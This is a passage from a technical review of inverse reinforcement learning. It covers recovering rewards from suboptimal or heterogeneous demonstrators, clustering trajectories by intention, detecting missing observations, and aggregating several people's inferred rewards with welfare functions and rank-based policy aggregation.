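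Adding copies of a demonstrator has no effect here, because each copy adds the same inequality. In the earlier choice between two actions, the good demonstrator might pick the better one 99% of the time and have a level of 0.01. No feasible reward can then favor the worse action by more than about 0.01, however many bad demonstrators with a level of 1 join the pool.

A new demonstrator removes rewards from the set exactly when some reward still in it would give them a loss above their declared level. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's declared level is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's occupancy that falls outside those pairs.

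To see why, consider a reward of 1/n on every pair already visited and 0 elsewhere. It makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it was in the set, but under it the new demonstrator falls short of optimal by α/n. With α = 0.2 and n = 500, the new demonstrator's level would have to be below 0.0004 to pass the test. This threshold is so low because the rewards must add up to 1 over all pairs. The set can still shrink at higher levels.

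### Recovery by closeness and by coverage

Let ρ* be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy, which nobody demonstrates. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared levels do not exclude the true reward. They measure error by the gap, which is the largest loss of ρ* under any reward left in the set. If the gap is zero, the truly optimal policy is optimal under every remaining reward, although other policies may also be optimal under some of them.

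Their first recovery theorem depends on closeness to the optimum:

gap ≤ ‖ρ − ρ*‖₁ + ε,

where ρ is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and ε is the same average of their levels. For a fixed reward, the loss of an average is the average of the losses, so ρ loses at most ε. No single reward exceeds 1, so replacing ρ with ρ* changes the return by at most the sum of the absolute differences between them. If one demonstrator differs from the optimum by 0.1 on this measure and has a level of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12, whatever the others do.

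The second theorem does not need anyone to be close to optimal. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which ρ* loses more than δ. The theorem asks for a reward r′ that makes ρ* optimal, and a demonstrator k, with two properties. Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ must raise the return of ρ* by more than that of ρₖ, and demonstrator k's loss under r′ must lie between εₖ − δ and εₖ. Their loss under r̃ is then

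loss(r̃, ρ*) + (r̃ − r′) · (ρ* − ρₖ) + loss(r′, ρₖ) > δ + 0 + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ.

This exceeds the declared level, so r̃ is not in the set. If the condition holds for every such wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues describe this as recovery through sufficient coverage and prove that finitely many demonstrators can be enough when δ is positive.

But the theorem requires more than having someone demonstrate each part of the task correctly. Suppose people face two separate tasks equally often, each with a right and a wrong action. Fay does the first task correctly and the second wrongly, and Gil does the reverse. If the true reward is ½ for each right action, Fay and Gil each lose ¼ and have a declared level of ¼.

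If the reward of ½ goes to each wrong action instead, Fay and Gil still lose exactly ¼ each, so this reward is also feasible. But under it the truly optimal policy earns nothing and loses ½. The learner therefore cannot tell which actions are right, even though Fay and Gil together demonstrate everything the optimal policy does and their levels are exact.

### What the experiments tested

Many rewards usually remain feasible, so Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse. In the example of Fay and Gil, this rule would select a reward that favours the right actions if the baseline did both tasks wrongly. A random baseline would not determine the choice, because it takes each action as often as Fay and Gil do on average.

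Kim and colleagues' first experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that offer shortcuts. A demonstrator who does not know about a portal walks as if it were not there. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and they repeated the experiment on 20 random maps. They measured how much the optimal policy loses under the recovered reward, so lower numbers are better.

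| What demonstrator k knows | Number of demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portals 1 to k | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Portals 1 to k | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Only portal k | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Only portal k | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the first two rows, each demonstrator is better than the one before, and the twentieth is optimal. In the last two, each demonstrator knows one portal, which the other 19 ignore. Fitting a likelihood to the pool therefore treats ignoring portals as normal. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved with more demonstrators, while the feasible-set method cut the loss by almost 90%.

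Kim and colleagues say their coverage theorem predicts the second case, but the theorem bounds the worst reward left in the set, and the experiment measured only the one the selection rule picked. The results show that the whole procedure works on these maps, but not how much the constraints contributed.

The second experiment used the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of any other. After training, the model scored a fully correct answer and one with a single wrong tool name for each of 200 test questions. The win rate is the share of questions on which the correct answer scored higher, and a reward that could not distinguish the answers would get 0.5. The feasible-set method averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator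 to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 0.323.

The choice of baseline probably explains much of this difference. The feasible-set method received a baseline answer in which every tool name was the placeholder "unknown", the same mistake the demonstrators make. With five demonstrators, a typical line has the correct tool in 20% of answers and the placeholder in 80%. Subtracting the baseline leaves +20% for the correct tool and −20% for the placeholder, so the selection rule favours the correct tool even before any constraint applies. Maximum entropy IRL had only the demonstrations, in which the placeholder is four times as common as the correct tool.

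Kim and colleagues also ran the maximum entropy baseline themselves, with precision set to 1 for every demonstrator. In the grid, where rewards add up to 1, that setting implies very unreliable demonstrators. In a single choice between two actions, they would pick the better one only 73% of the time, even if the rewards differed as much as possible. The simulated demonstrators followed fixed routes, so a higher precision might have suited them better. Neither experiment included IRLEED, which estimates precision from the data, so the results do not show which of the two remedies works better.

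### Where the suboptimality levels come from

The feasible-set approach replaces the difficulty of modelling errors with that of declaring how large they are. Suppose someone sets the limit on the pavement walker's loss too low, at 0.3 instead of 0.7. The grass weight must then lie between −1.71 and −1.38, which excludes the true value of −1. The mistake does not make the linear programme infeasible, because a constant reward satisfies any set of limits, so it can go unnoticed.

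Setting the levels too high is safer but excludes fewer rewards. The coverage theorem requires nearly exact levels, with each demonstrator's true loss within δ of the declared level. In effect, the learner can do without good demonstrators if it has precise loss levels for the available ones.

When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data. This works if there is a separate way to measure success, such as checking whether an arithmetic answer is correct. It is harder when the demonstrations are the only evidence of what people want.

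Both IRLEED and the feasible-set method also need each trajectory labelled with the person who produced it. Without these labels, the learner can only require that the pool's average loss not exceed the average of the demonstrators' limits. If Ana, whose limit is 0, and the walker on the pavement, whose limit is 0.7, make equal numbers of trips, the average limit is 0.35. The feasible grass weights then run from −2.49 to −0.93. This range now includes weights for which the pavement is the better route and Ana is mistaken.

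Both methods assume that all demonstrators share one reward. Ben takes the pavement because he minds the grass more than Ana does, and under her weights this choice loses 0.639 in reward. A declared limit of 0.7 on this loss therefore fits Ben as well as it fits a walker with Ana's aims who did not notice the crossing.

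## What if the demonstrators want different things?

Ana and Ben don't need to share a reward if the learner can infer one for each of them. When the dataset records who made each trip, the learner can run IRL on each person's trips separately. With pooled demonstrations, it must also work out which trajectories belong together from the trajectories alone.

### Sorting trajectories and learning rewards in turn

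*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) assumes that K different intentions produced the dataset, each with its own reward weights and share of the trajectories. The algorithm is given neither the rewards nor the grouping of trajectories by intention, so it starts from random guesses and alternates between using the rewards to group the trajectories and running ordinary IRL on each group to estimate its rewards. This technique is called expectation-maximisation (EM).

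The sorting step applies Bayes' rule. The probability that trajectory τᵢ belongs to group j is

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ P(τᵢ | θⱼ) / Σₖ ρₖ P(τᵢ | θₖ),

where θⱼ holds the group's current reward weights and ρⱼ is its current share of the dataset. The fitting step sets each group's new share to the average of its zᵢⱼ. It then finds the group's new weights by maximum likelihood IRL on the whole dataset, with trajectory i counted zᵢⱼ times.

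Suppose each walk passes three lawns, and every lawn offers the same two routes as the grid. The current guess is that there are two groups of equal size, with grass weights of −1 and −3 and a goal weight of 1. Members of the first group cross a lawn 65% of the time, and members of the second cross 24% of the time. The table shows how likely a member of each group is to make one particular sequence of choices.

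| Lawns crossed | Probability in the −1 group | Probability in the −3 group | Share assigned to the −1 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.014 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.044 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.139 | 36% |
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.439 | 9% |

If the dataset contains one walk of each kind, the −1 group now holds 2.18 of the four walks, or 54%. With each walk counted by its assigned share, this group crosses 73% of its lawns and the other group crosses 23%. The grass weights that reproduce these crossing rates are −0.61 and −3.08, and the next round uses them to sort the walks again.

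The method needs several choices in each trajectory. If every walk passed only one lawn, the data would give only the share of crossings, which a model with one group could fit as well as a model with two. If every walk passed three lawns, the frequencies of zero, one, two and three crossings would give three independent numbers, just enough to determine two crossing rates and the size of one group.

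The groups consist of trajectories rather than people. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who goes to the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. Ideally, these two trips would end up in different groups. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) instead divides the observed state-action pairs into groups that simpler rewards can explain, so a single trip may be split across several groups.

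To act for a newcomer, the algorithm observes one of their trajectories, calculates the probability that they belong to each group, and plans with the average of the group rewards weighted by those probabilities. As with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, this plan has the highest expected return given the learner's uncertainty. With grass weights of −1 and −3, a newcomer who crosses two of three lawns gets an average weight of −1.46, and the robot crosses the grass for them. For a newcomer who crosses only one lawn, the average is −2.27, and the robot keeps to the pavement. The algorithm averages here because it is uncertain what one person wants, not to compromise between several people.

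### Choosing where to start

EM improves the likelihood until it can improve it no further, and the solution it reaches depends on where it started. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that solutions with almost the same likelihood can contain rewards of very different quality. To give EM a warm start, they add up the features of each trajectory, cluster these totals with a standard algorithm such as k-means, and fit a reward to each cluster. EM then starts from those rewards.

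This works if people with different aims also accumulate clearly different features. Leaving aside untypical trajectories, the separation condition is

f(τ) · (f(τₐ) − f(τ_b)) ≥ d > 0,

where f gives the feature totals, τ and τₐ are any two trajectories from one group, and τ_b is any trajectory that this group never produces. Each group's feature totals must also lie close together compared with the margin d.

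Suppose Ana always crosses the grass and Ben always takes the pavement. Their totals for the grass and goal features are (0.9, 8.1) and (0, 6.561). For Ben the left side is 6.561 × (6.561 − 8.1) ≈ −10.1, so the condition fails. Subtracting the average of the two vectors from each gives (0.45, 0.77) and (−0.45, −0.77), and the left side becomes 1.59 for both. Snoswell and colleagues recommend this shift, which does not change the best maximum entropy model.

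They prove that when the condition holds and the clustering is mostly right, another round of EM would barely change the warm start's assignments. They call this "nearly optimal." The theorem shows that EM starts close to a stopping point, but it does not bound the error in the rewards.

Their experiments give more direct evidence about the rewards. They simulated walkers who each preferred one of three kinds of terrain, and gave the learner 100 unlabelled demonstrations on each of 100 random maps. They then paired the learned rewards with the true ones in the most favourable way and measured, for each pair, the value lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one.

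| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Grouping error (0 is perfect) | Value lost | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 0.13 | 6.75 | 20.05 |
| Warm start | 3.4 | 0.03 | 3.70 | 19.65 |
| True groups given to the learner | – | 0.04 | 3.65 | 19.65 |

The warm start did about as well as knowing the true groups. The random start lost almost twice as much value but fit held-out demonstrations nearly as well, so an analyst who didn't know the true rewards would have had little reason to reject it.

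Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to GPS records of taxi trips in Porto from 2013 and 2014. The road network had 292,604 segments, described by 24 features for road type, number of lanes and part of the city. A preliminary clustering suggested about three groups. In each of eight runs, they trained on 1,000 trips and tested on 8,000. The warm start shortened training from 198 minutes to 68, but it fitted the test trips no better than a random start and led to largely similar rewards. A simpler version, which used each cluster's average features as its starting weights, saved no time. Snoswell and colleagues think this is because the taxi data substantially violate the separation condition.

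Snoswell and colleagues report that 85 to 90% of the drivers shared a preference for higher speed limits. Most favoured the northern and western suburbs, perhaps because of a ring road there, and the remaining groups preferred eastern suburbs or roads other than highways. But the method sorts trips rather than drivers, so these percentages are shares of trips. They note that a driver may choose a route because the passenger asked for the fastest or cheapest one. They did not compare three rewards with one, so we can't tell from the study whether the trips needed more than one reward.

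### How many groups are there?

EM needs the number of groups in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids this by using a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over ways of dividing data into any number of groups. Before the learner considers a trajectory's contents, the probability that the trajectory joins an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and the probability that it starts a new one is proportional to a number α. If nine other trajectories form groups of six and three, and α is 1, the tenth has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one and a 10% chance of starting a new one.

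The algorithm proposes a group for each trajectory with these probabilities. If the group is new, the algorithm draws its reward from a prior distribution. It then divides the trajectory's likelihood under the proposed reward by its likelihood under the current one, and accepts the move with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. For a walk across all three lawns, it would always accept a move from the −3 group to the −1 group, but would accept the reverse move only 5% of the time. The algorithm then adjusts each group's reward with a random step that tends towards a better fit. After many rounds, it has a sample of plausible groupings, which may have different numbers of groups.

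The analyst no longer sets the number of groups but still influences it through α. Under the process, the prior expected number of groups for 100 trajectories is about 5 if α is 1 and about 16 if α is 5.

Choi and Kim tested the method on trajectories from three simulated drivers on a three-lane highway.

| Method | Average number of groups found | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for every trajectory | – | 0.52 |
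| EM with at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM with at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, two choices of prior | 3.1 and 3.3 | 0.36 and 0.35 |

EM did worst when it was limited to three groups, the true number. It usually found fewer, which suggests that it merged drivers with different aims, and this hurt performance far more than not grouping the trajectories at all. With a higher limit, it avoided some of these mergers. In a separate grid-world test, neither clustering method did better than learning separate rewards when there were only a few trajectories per reward, because there was too little data to group them reliably.

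In these simulations, the experimenters set the true number of groups. Snoswell and colleagues likewise found that grouping error was lowest at three groups when there were three kinds of walker, but calculating that error requires knowing the true groups. With real data, analysts choose the number using withheld trajectories or criteria that weigh a better fit against extra parameters. There may also be no true number. If people's grass weights vary continuously, analysts can detect finer differences with more data, which can justify more groups.

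### Individual rewards with a shared prior

When the demonstrators' preferences vary by degree, the learner can infer a separate reward for each demonstration and assume that these rewards come from a common distribution. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) takes this approach with several structured priors, which express how closely the analyst believes the demonstrators' rewards or policies are related. The learner infers the common distribution along with the individual rewards, so each demonstration provides some information about the rewards behind the others.

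The simplest case is a single weight with normal distributions throughout. Suppose grass weights in the population average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and one walker's trips suggest a weight of −5. If that estimate has a standard error of 2, the combined estimate is

(1² × (−5) + 2² × (−2)) / (1² + 2²) = −2.6.

With many more trips and a standard error of 0.5, it would be −4.4. The less data a person has, the more this method pulls their estimated reward away from their own data and toward the average.

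The form of the prior matters when there is little data on each person. If half the population has a weight of −1 and half has −3, a bell-shaped prior draws uncertain estimates towards −2, a weight that nobody has. A mixture of two groups would draw them towards −1 or −3. Pooling leaves little data on each person because the learner has to treat each trajectory as if it came from a different person.

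### A common task and individual strategies

The decomposition that Chen and colleagues proposed for demonstrators with different strategies is

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ R̃ᵢ.

R₀ is the task reward, R̃ᵢ is the reward for strategy i, and αᵢ sets that strategy's influence. Separate neural networks compute R₀ and each R̃ᵢ. Each strategy has its own adversarial classifier, whose errors adjust both the R₀ network and that strategy's network, so demonstrations of every strategy train R₀ but only those of strategy i train R̃ᵢ. A penalty on the size of R̃ᵢ pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R₀. Chen and colleagues call this distillation, a term for training one network to reproduce what others have learned.

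In their simulations of 20 ways of balancing a pendulum, the learned strategy rewards also correlated with the true strategic preferences. The average correlation was 0.779, compared with 0.635 for adversarial IRL trained on each strategy separately. The difference was only just statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.043). For 16 of the 20 strategies, the matching behaviour scored highest under the learned strategy reward.

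Chen and colleagues also recorded ten graduate students who guided a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls. Each student demonstrated a push, a slice and a topspin stroke on the forehand and the backhand, three times each. After 30 minutes of training per strategy, the robot hit 83% of the balls fed to it, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The task reward averaged 1.476 on successful demonstrations and 1.284 on copies altered so that the return failed.

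These results show that the method can work with human movements, but not that it can discover what different people want. The experimenters told the students which stroke to play, kept only successful attempts that closely resembled it, and gave the algorithm the stroke labels. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a method that infers the labels, which would bring back the problem of sorting the trajectories.

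The split also depends on who is in the dataset, because the demonstrations constrain only the sum of the two parts, as in IRLEED. If every demonstrator happened to lean the pendulum to the left, the lean would become part of the task reward. The shared part also may not match what any one demonstrator wants. With a squared penalty, Ana and Ben's shared grass weight would be −2, the mean of their own weights, even if neither of them has that weight.

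### Shared constraints and individual preferences

Demonstrators who want different things can also share a set of rules. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that everyone avoids the same forbidden states but that groups have different rewards in the rest of the environment. Their algorithm sorts the trajectories into groups with EM, then considers the states that no demonstrator visited. Forbidding such a state rules out some trajectories that never occurred, which makes the observed ones more probable. At each step, the algorithm forbids the state whose removal increases the likelihood most, and it stops when the improvement is too small.

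In a small grid world, one simulated expert preferred grass and another preferred rocks, and neither was allowed to enter water. From ten unlabelled trajectories from each expert, the algorithm recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that neither expert had reason to enter. A state that nobody visits may be forbidden, unpleasant or just out of the way. Adding experts with other aims helps only if their routes take them there.

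The same experiment shows how weak the evidence for several groups can be. Over 50 repetitions, the average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.732 with one group and −203.699 with two, an improvement that Shah and colleagues call statistically significant. If each repetition used 20 trajectories, as in the main experiment, the total gain was about 0.7 per repetition. A second group adds four reward weights and a group share. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, those five parameters are justified only if the gain is more than 5. An analyst using this rule would have concluded that there was one group, although the data came from two experts with opposite tastes. The mean squared error of the recovered constraints was also similar, at 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two.

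### Different aims or different skill?

Even a correct grouping does not explain why the groups differ. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the individual term represents a strategic preference. Beliaev and Pedarsani use almost the same formula, but their individual term represents a person's error in judging a shared reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and suggest that their method might also separate out suboptimal behaviour.

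Suppose all the walkers have Ana's weights. Half of them cross the grass, and the other half haven't noticed that they can. EM would put the second half in a group that appears to dislike grass intensely. A robot that respected this apparent preference would keep them on the slower route, when they would be better off if it showed them the crossing.

Behaviour in other situations could separate the two explanations. If the detour along the pavement took six moves, it would return 5.31, slightly less than the 5.4 that Ben gets from crossing. Ben would then cross more often than not, whereas a walker who was unaware of the crossing would still go round. To use this evidence, the learner needs trips with detours of different lengths and a model that allows for unawareness.

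Differences in consistency can also look like differences in aims, because Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use one fixed noise level for everybody. EM may then put two walkers with the same aims in different groups. If the learner averages the groups' rewards, the less consistent walker will count for less.

The problem is again easier when the data is labelled to show which trajectories came from the same agent. Snoswell and colleagues describe a related method by Ramponi and colleagues (2020) that uses such labels to group agents instead of trajectories. A habit that persists across all of someone's trips is then easier to tell from chance, although it may still be either a preference or a persistent mistake.

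### Information that the dataset lacks

Demonstrators may also appear to disagree because they could see something the learner cannot. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe Treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B has the higher reward and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A clustering method might instead split the doctors into those who prefer A and those who prefer B. Both results are wrong, because all the doctors have the same aim and follow the same rule.

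Benac and colleagues ask how much would have to be missing for everyone to have acted almost optimally under one reward. Their method first fits a shared reward to the recorded data and freezes it. It then gives each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, its own small adjustments to the reward:

r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₖₐ.

Here r is the shared reward for action a in recorded state x. The function κ is close to 1 when x is near the point μₖ and falls towards 0 as x moves away, so each coefficient zₖₐ changes the reward of one action in one region. The method searches for the smallest coefficients that explain the episode's actions. The average sum of their absolute values measures how much information may be missing.

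They tested this on simulated navigation tasks in which hidden variables determined whether the agent should turn left or right, and on intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure.

| Data | Actions matched by the shared reward | Actions matched after adjustment | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, one hidden variable | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
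| Two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Intensive care, only time visible | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Intensive care, time and weakly predictive variables visible | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables visible | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The navigation percentages cover only the regions where the agent has to turn. The size of the adjustment grew with the number of hidden variables, not the number of turns. In a cancer treatment simulator, the adjustment rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as Benac and colleagues hid more of the patient's condition. The higher percentages after adjustment measure the model's fit, not its predictive accuracy, because the method chooses each episode's adjustments using the same actions it then matches.

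In the navigation tasks, the adjustments formed separate clusters that corresponded to the values of the hidden variables. A clustering method could easily misclassify these as groups of agents with different aims. The intensive care records suggest the same can happen with real data. Giving the learner all the recorded variables cut the adjustment by 59%, so much of the variation that had looked like inconsistency reflected patients' measurements. The remaining adjustment of 5.63 could equally reflect unrecorded bedside observations or differences in clinicians' priorities or habits. The method cannot distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that the clinicians acted almost optimally and shared one reward.

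Knowing which doctor made each decision would help with the blood pressure example. If every doctor gave Treatment A to about a quarter of their patients, a missing variable would be a likely explanation. If a quarter of the doctors always gave A and the rest always gave B, different preferences would be more likely, unless those doctors treated different kinds of patients. The remedy depends on the explanation. If blood pressure is missing, the learner can't identify the patients who need Treatment A, whichever inferred reward it uses, so someone has to start recording blood pressure.

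## Should rewards be inferred together, or separately and then combined?

A robot that serves both Ana and Ben has to take one route, so even if the learner knows each person's reward, someone has to decide how to combine them. Merging the trajectories before inferring a reward also combines the two rewards, but without requiring anyone to specify how.

### Two procedures

Fickinger and colleagues call the general problem multi-principal apprenticeship learning. The robot observes trajectories from N people, each with a private reward, and tries to maximise W(R₁, …, R_N). Here W is a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's rewards into one objective, such as their sum or their minimum. Write ξᵢ for person i's trajectories, IRL for a procedure that turns trajectories into a reward, and RL for one that turns a reward into an optimal policy. The two procedures are then

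- pool-first: RL(IRL(ξ₁, …, ξ_N))
- infer-first: RL(W(IRL(ξ₁), …, IRL(ξ_N))).

The two methods generally give different results because behaviour is not a linear function of reward. Pool-first averages people's behaviour and fits one reward to that average, whereas infer-first with a sum averages the rewards themselves. For Ana and Ben, the pooled grass weight ranged from −2.43 to −1.48 as their shares of the trips changed. Infer-first gives −2, the mean of their two weights, whatever the shares, because extra trips by one person only make the estimate of that person's weight more precise.

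Pooling demonstrations can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Suppose a gardening robot has four possible plans. Hugo gets 1 unit of reward for each hour spent on roses, Iris gets 1 for each hour spent on vegetables, and both choose according to the maximum entropy model.

| Plan | Hours on roses | Hours on vegetables | Share of pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 30.5% |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 30.5% |
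| C | 2 | 2 | 21.4% |
| D | 1.8 | 1.8 | 17.5% |

Hugo and Iris mostly choose plans with a total of 3 hours, although plan C offers 4. A pooled reward with one weight per feature can match these choices only if both weights are about −0.47. It therefore ranks D above C, although both people prefer C. Inferring each person's reward separately gives weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding them leads to C being chosen.

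Researchers have found the same failure with pairwise comparisons, the usual data for fine-tuning language models. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Ge and colleagues (2024) and later Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that an optimally trained linear reward can violate a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that using polynomial rewards of any fixed degree does not prevent this, even with two features and three voters. More data may not help either. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the share of runs with a violation rose to 100% as the number of comparisons per pair grew from 5 to 2,000.

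These failures depend on restricting the form of the reward. If each gardening plan had its own reward value, the pooled fit would rank C above D, because both people choose C more often than D.

### Three rules for three people

In the earlier choice between A and B, the three people's reward differences (A minus B) were +2, +2 and −6. Pooling their choices gave an estimated difference of +0.36, so the robot picked A. Suppose instead that the learner infers all three differences correctly and then applies a welfare function to them.

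The raw sum is 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, which favours B. If the learner first rescales each person's rewards so that their best and worst options are 1 unit apart, the differences become +1, +1 and −1, which sum to +1 and favour A. With only two options, summing the rescaled rewards amounts to a majority vote.

The minimum scores an option by how the worst-off person fares under it. The learner therefore has to know how well off each person is to begin with, as well as how much each person's reward differs between options.

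| Assumption about the zero point | Rewards from A | Rewards from B | Minimum favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's worse option is worth 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 6 | Neither |
| Each person's better option is worth 0 | 0, 0, −6 | −2, −2, 0 | B |
| As in the first row, but the third person has 10 more | 2, 2, 10 | 0, 0, 16 | A |

All three rows have the same differences, so all three predict the same choices.

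The result of taking the minimum also depends on when the learner takes it. Fickinger and colleagues apply W to the rewards in each state in their first paper, but to the total reward of a trajectory in a paper from later the same year. Suppose one plan gives Ana 4 and Ben 0 at the first step and the reverse at the second, and another gives each of them 1 at both steps. Taking the minimum at each step scores the plans 0 and 2, so it selects the second plan, even though the first would give each person a total of 4 instead of 2.

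Summing people's rewards and then discounting gives the same total as discounting each person's rewards and then summing, provided everyone has the same discount factor. When discount factors differ, a single summed reward with one discount factor may not represent everyone's returns. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) therefore adds up each person's discounted return. Suppose that at each step a robot can give either 1.5 to someone with a discount factor of 0.5 or 1 to someone with a discount factor of 0.9. It maximises the sum by serving the impatient person at the first step and the patient person at every later step.

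Other rules fall between the sum and the minimum. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) describes a family of averages with a parameter p, which gives the ordinary mean at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 and the minimum at p = −∞. For the rules in between, the result depends on whether the learner evaluates welfare in each run or only after averaging over runs. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between Ana's favourite and Ben's may leave one of them with nothing in each run, yet treat them equally on average.

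### Why behaviour does not fix the scale

Behaviour reveals the scale of a reward only in the maximum entropy model, and only if the noise level λ is known. A learner that assumes λ = 1 for everyone recovers each person's reward divided by their own λ. Adding up these rewards gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more about the outcome.

Constants and shaping terms don't change which policy has the highest sum in that environment, but they can change which policy has the highest minimum.

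*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) collects results from social choice theory on which rules are available under different assumptions about comparability. The rules must follow any unanimous preference, and their ranking of two outcomes must not depend on how people feel about a third.

| What the planner can compare between people | Available rule |
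|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not gains and losses | Minimum (with a mild further condition on fairness) |
| Gains and losses, but not who is worse off | Weighted sum |
| Both | Average plus a term for how unequal people are |
| Neither | None |

Inverse reinforcement learning without further assumptions falls in the last row. Shilov and colleagues show that a rule becomes possible in this case if the ranking may depend on one fixed benchmark outcome. The rule, which economists call Nash welfare, multiplies people's gains over the benchmark. Doubling one person's reward doubles the product for every outcome, so the ranking stays the same.

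The usual response is to normalise, but each way of normalising is a decision about how much weight each person gets. Suppose the three people discover an option C that the first two hate. Their rewards for A, B and C are 2, 0 and −10, while the third person rates C halfway between A and B. Scaling each person's rewards to a range of one shrinks the first two people's preference for A over B to 1/6 each. The third person's preference for B still counts as 1, so adding C changes the option with the highest scaled sum from A to B, even though nobody would choose C.

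*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) normalises a person's weights in two ways, making them either add up to 1 or have length 1. The two are equivalent for one person, but they can give different results when several people's weights are added. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two features and another cares about both equally. In the combined weights, the first feature counts 3 times as much as the second if each person's weights add up to 1, and 2.4 times as much if they have length 1.

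Scaling errors can be worse when rewards are combined by taking the minimum. If one person's scores are always the lowest, nobody else's scores affect the result. *MPO* (2025), which combines reward models for language models, calls normalisation particularly crucial when the minimum is used.

A common unit of utility would help. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines one as a change in the outcome, such as an extra unit of some good, that raises everybody's utility by the same amount. A shift between A and B can't be that unit, because any shift towards A harms the third person. Time or money might work, but they can give different results. Suppose the first two people would each wait 2 minutes or pay $10 to get A, and the third would wait 6 minutes or pay $5 to get B. B then wins by 6 to 4 in minutes, but A wins by 20 to 5 in dollars.

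Caradonna and Raines show that, for preferences over lotteries with money prizes, the weighted sum, the range-scaled sum and Nash welfare all amount to adding up utilities in a common unit, and differ only in this choice of unit. They conclude that when several units are possible, choosing one requires further economic or normative considerations. In the example, a planner who counts dollars gives more influence to people with money to spare, and no further demonstrations could show whether that is fair. Shilov and colleagues likewise note that politics or social agreement can decide what counts as comparable.

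### Combining policies by rank

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the problem of scale by using only each person's ranking of the possible policies. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change this ranking. But even the six-cell grid has 4⁶ = 4,096 deterministic policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states, so listing them all soon becomes impossible.

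They replace counting with volume. Each policy corresponds to a point in the polytope K of achievable occupancy measures. If person i's return from a policy is v, its rank is

Fᵢ(v) = volume of the part of K where person i's return is at most v ÷ volume of K.

This is the probability that person i likes the policy at least as much as one drawn uniformly from K. A learner can estimate it by sampling, and Alamdari and colleagues then adapt several voting and fairness rules:

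- The Borda count picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks.
- Quantile fairness makes the lowest rank as high as possible.
- The proportional veto core lets any group containing x% of the people rule out x% of the policies.

Quantile fairness guarantees everyone a rank of at least 1/e, about 37%, however many people there are and whatever they want. This follows from an inequality due to Grünbaum, which states that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policy at the centre of mass of K therefore reaches this rank for everyone, though better policies usually exist. To find the best one, the algorithm guesses a rank q, calculates the return each person needs to reach it, and uses linear programming to check whether some policy gives everyone that much. It raises q if such a policy exists and lowers q if not.

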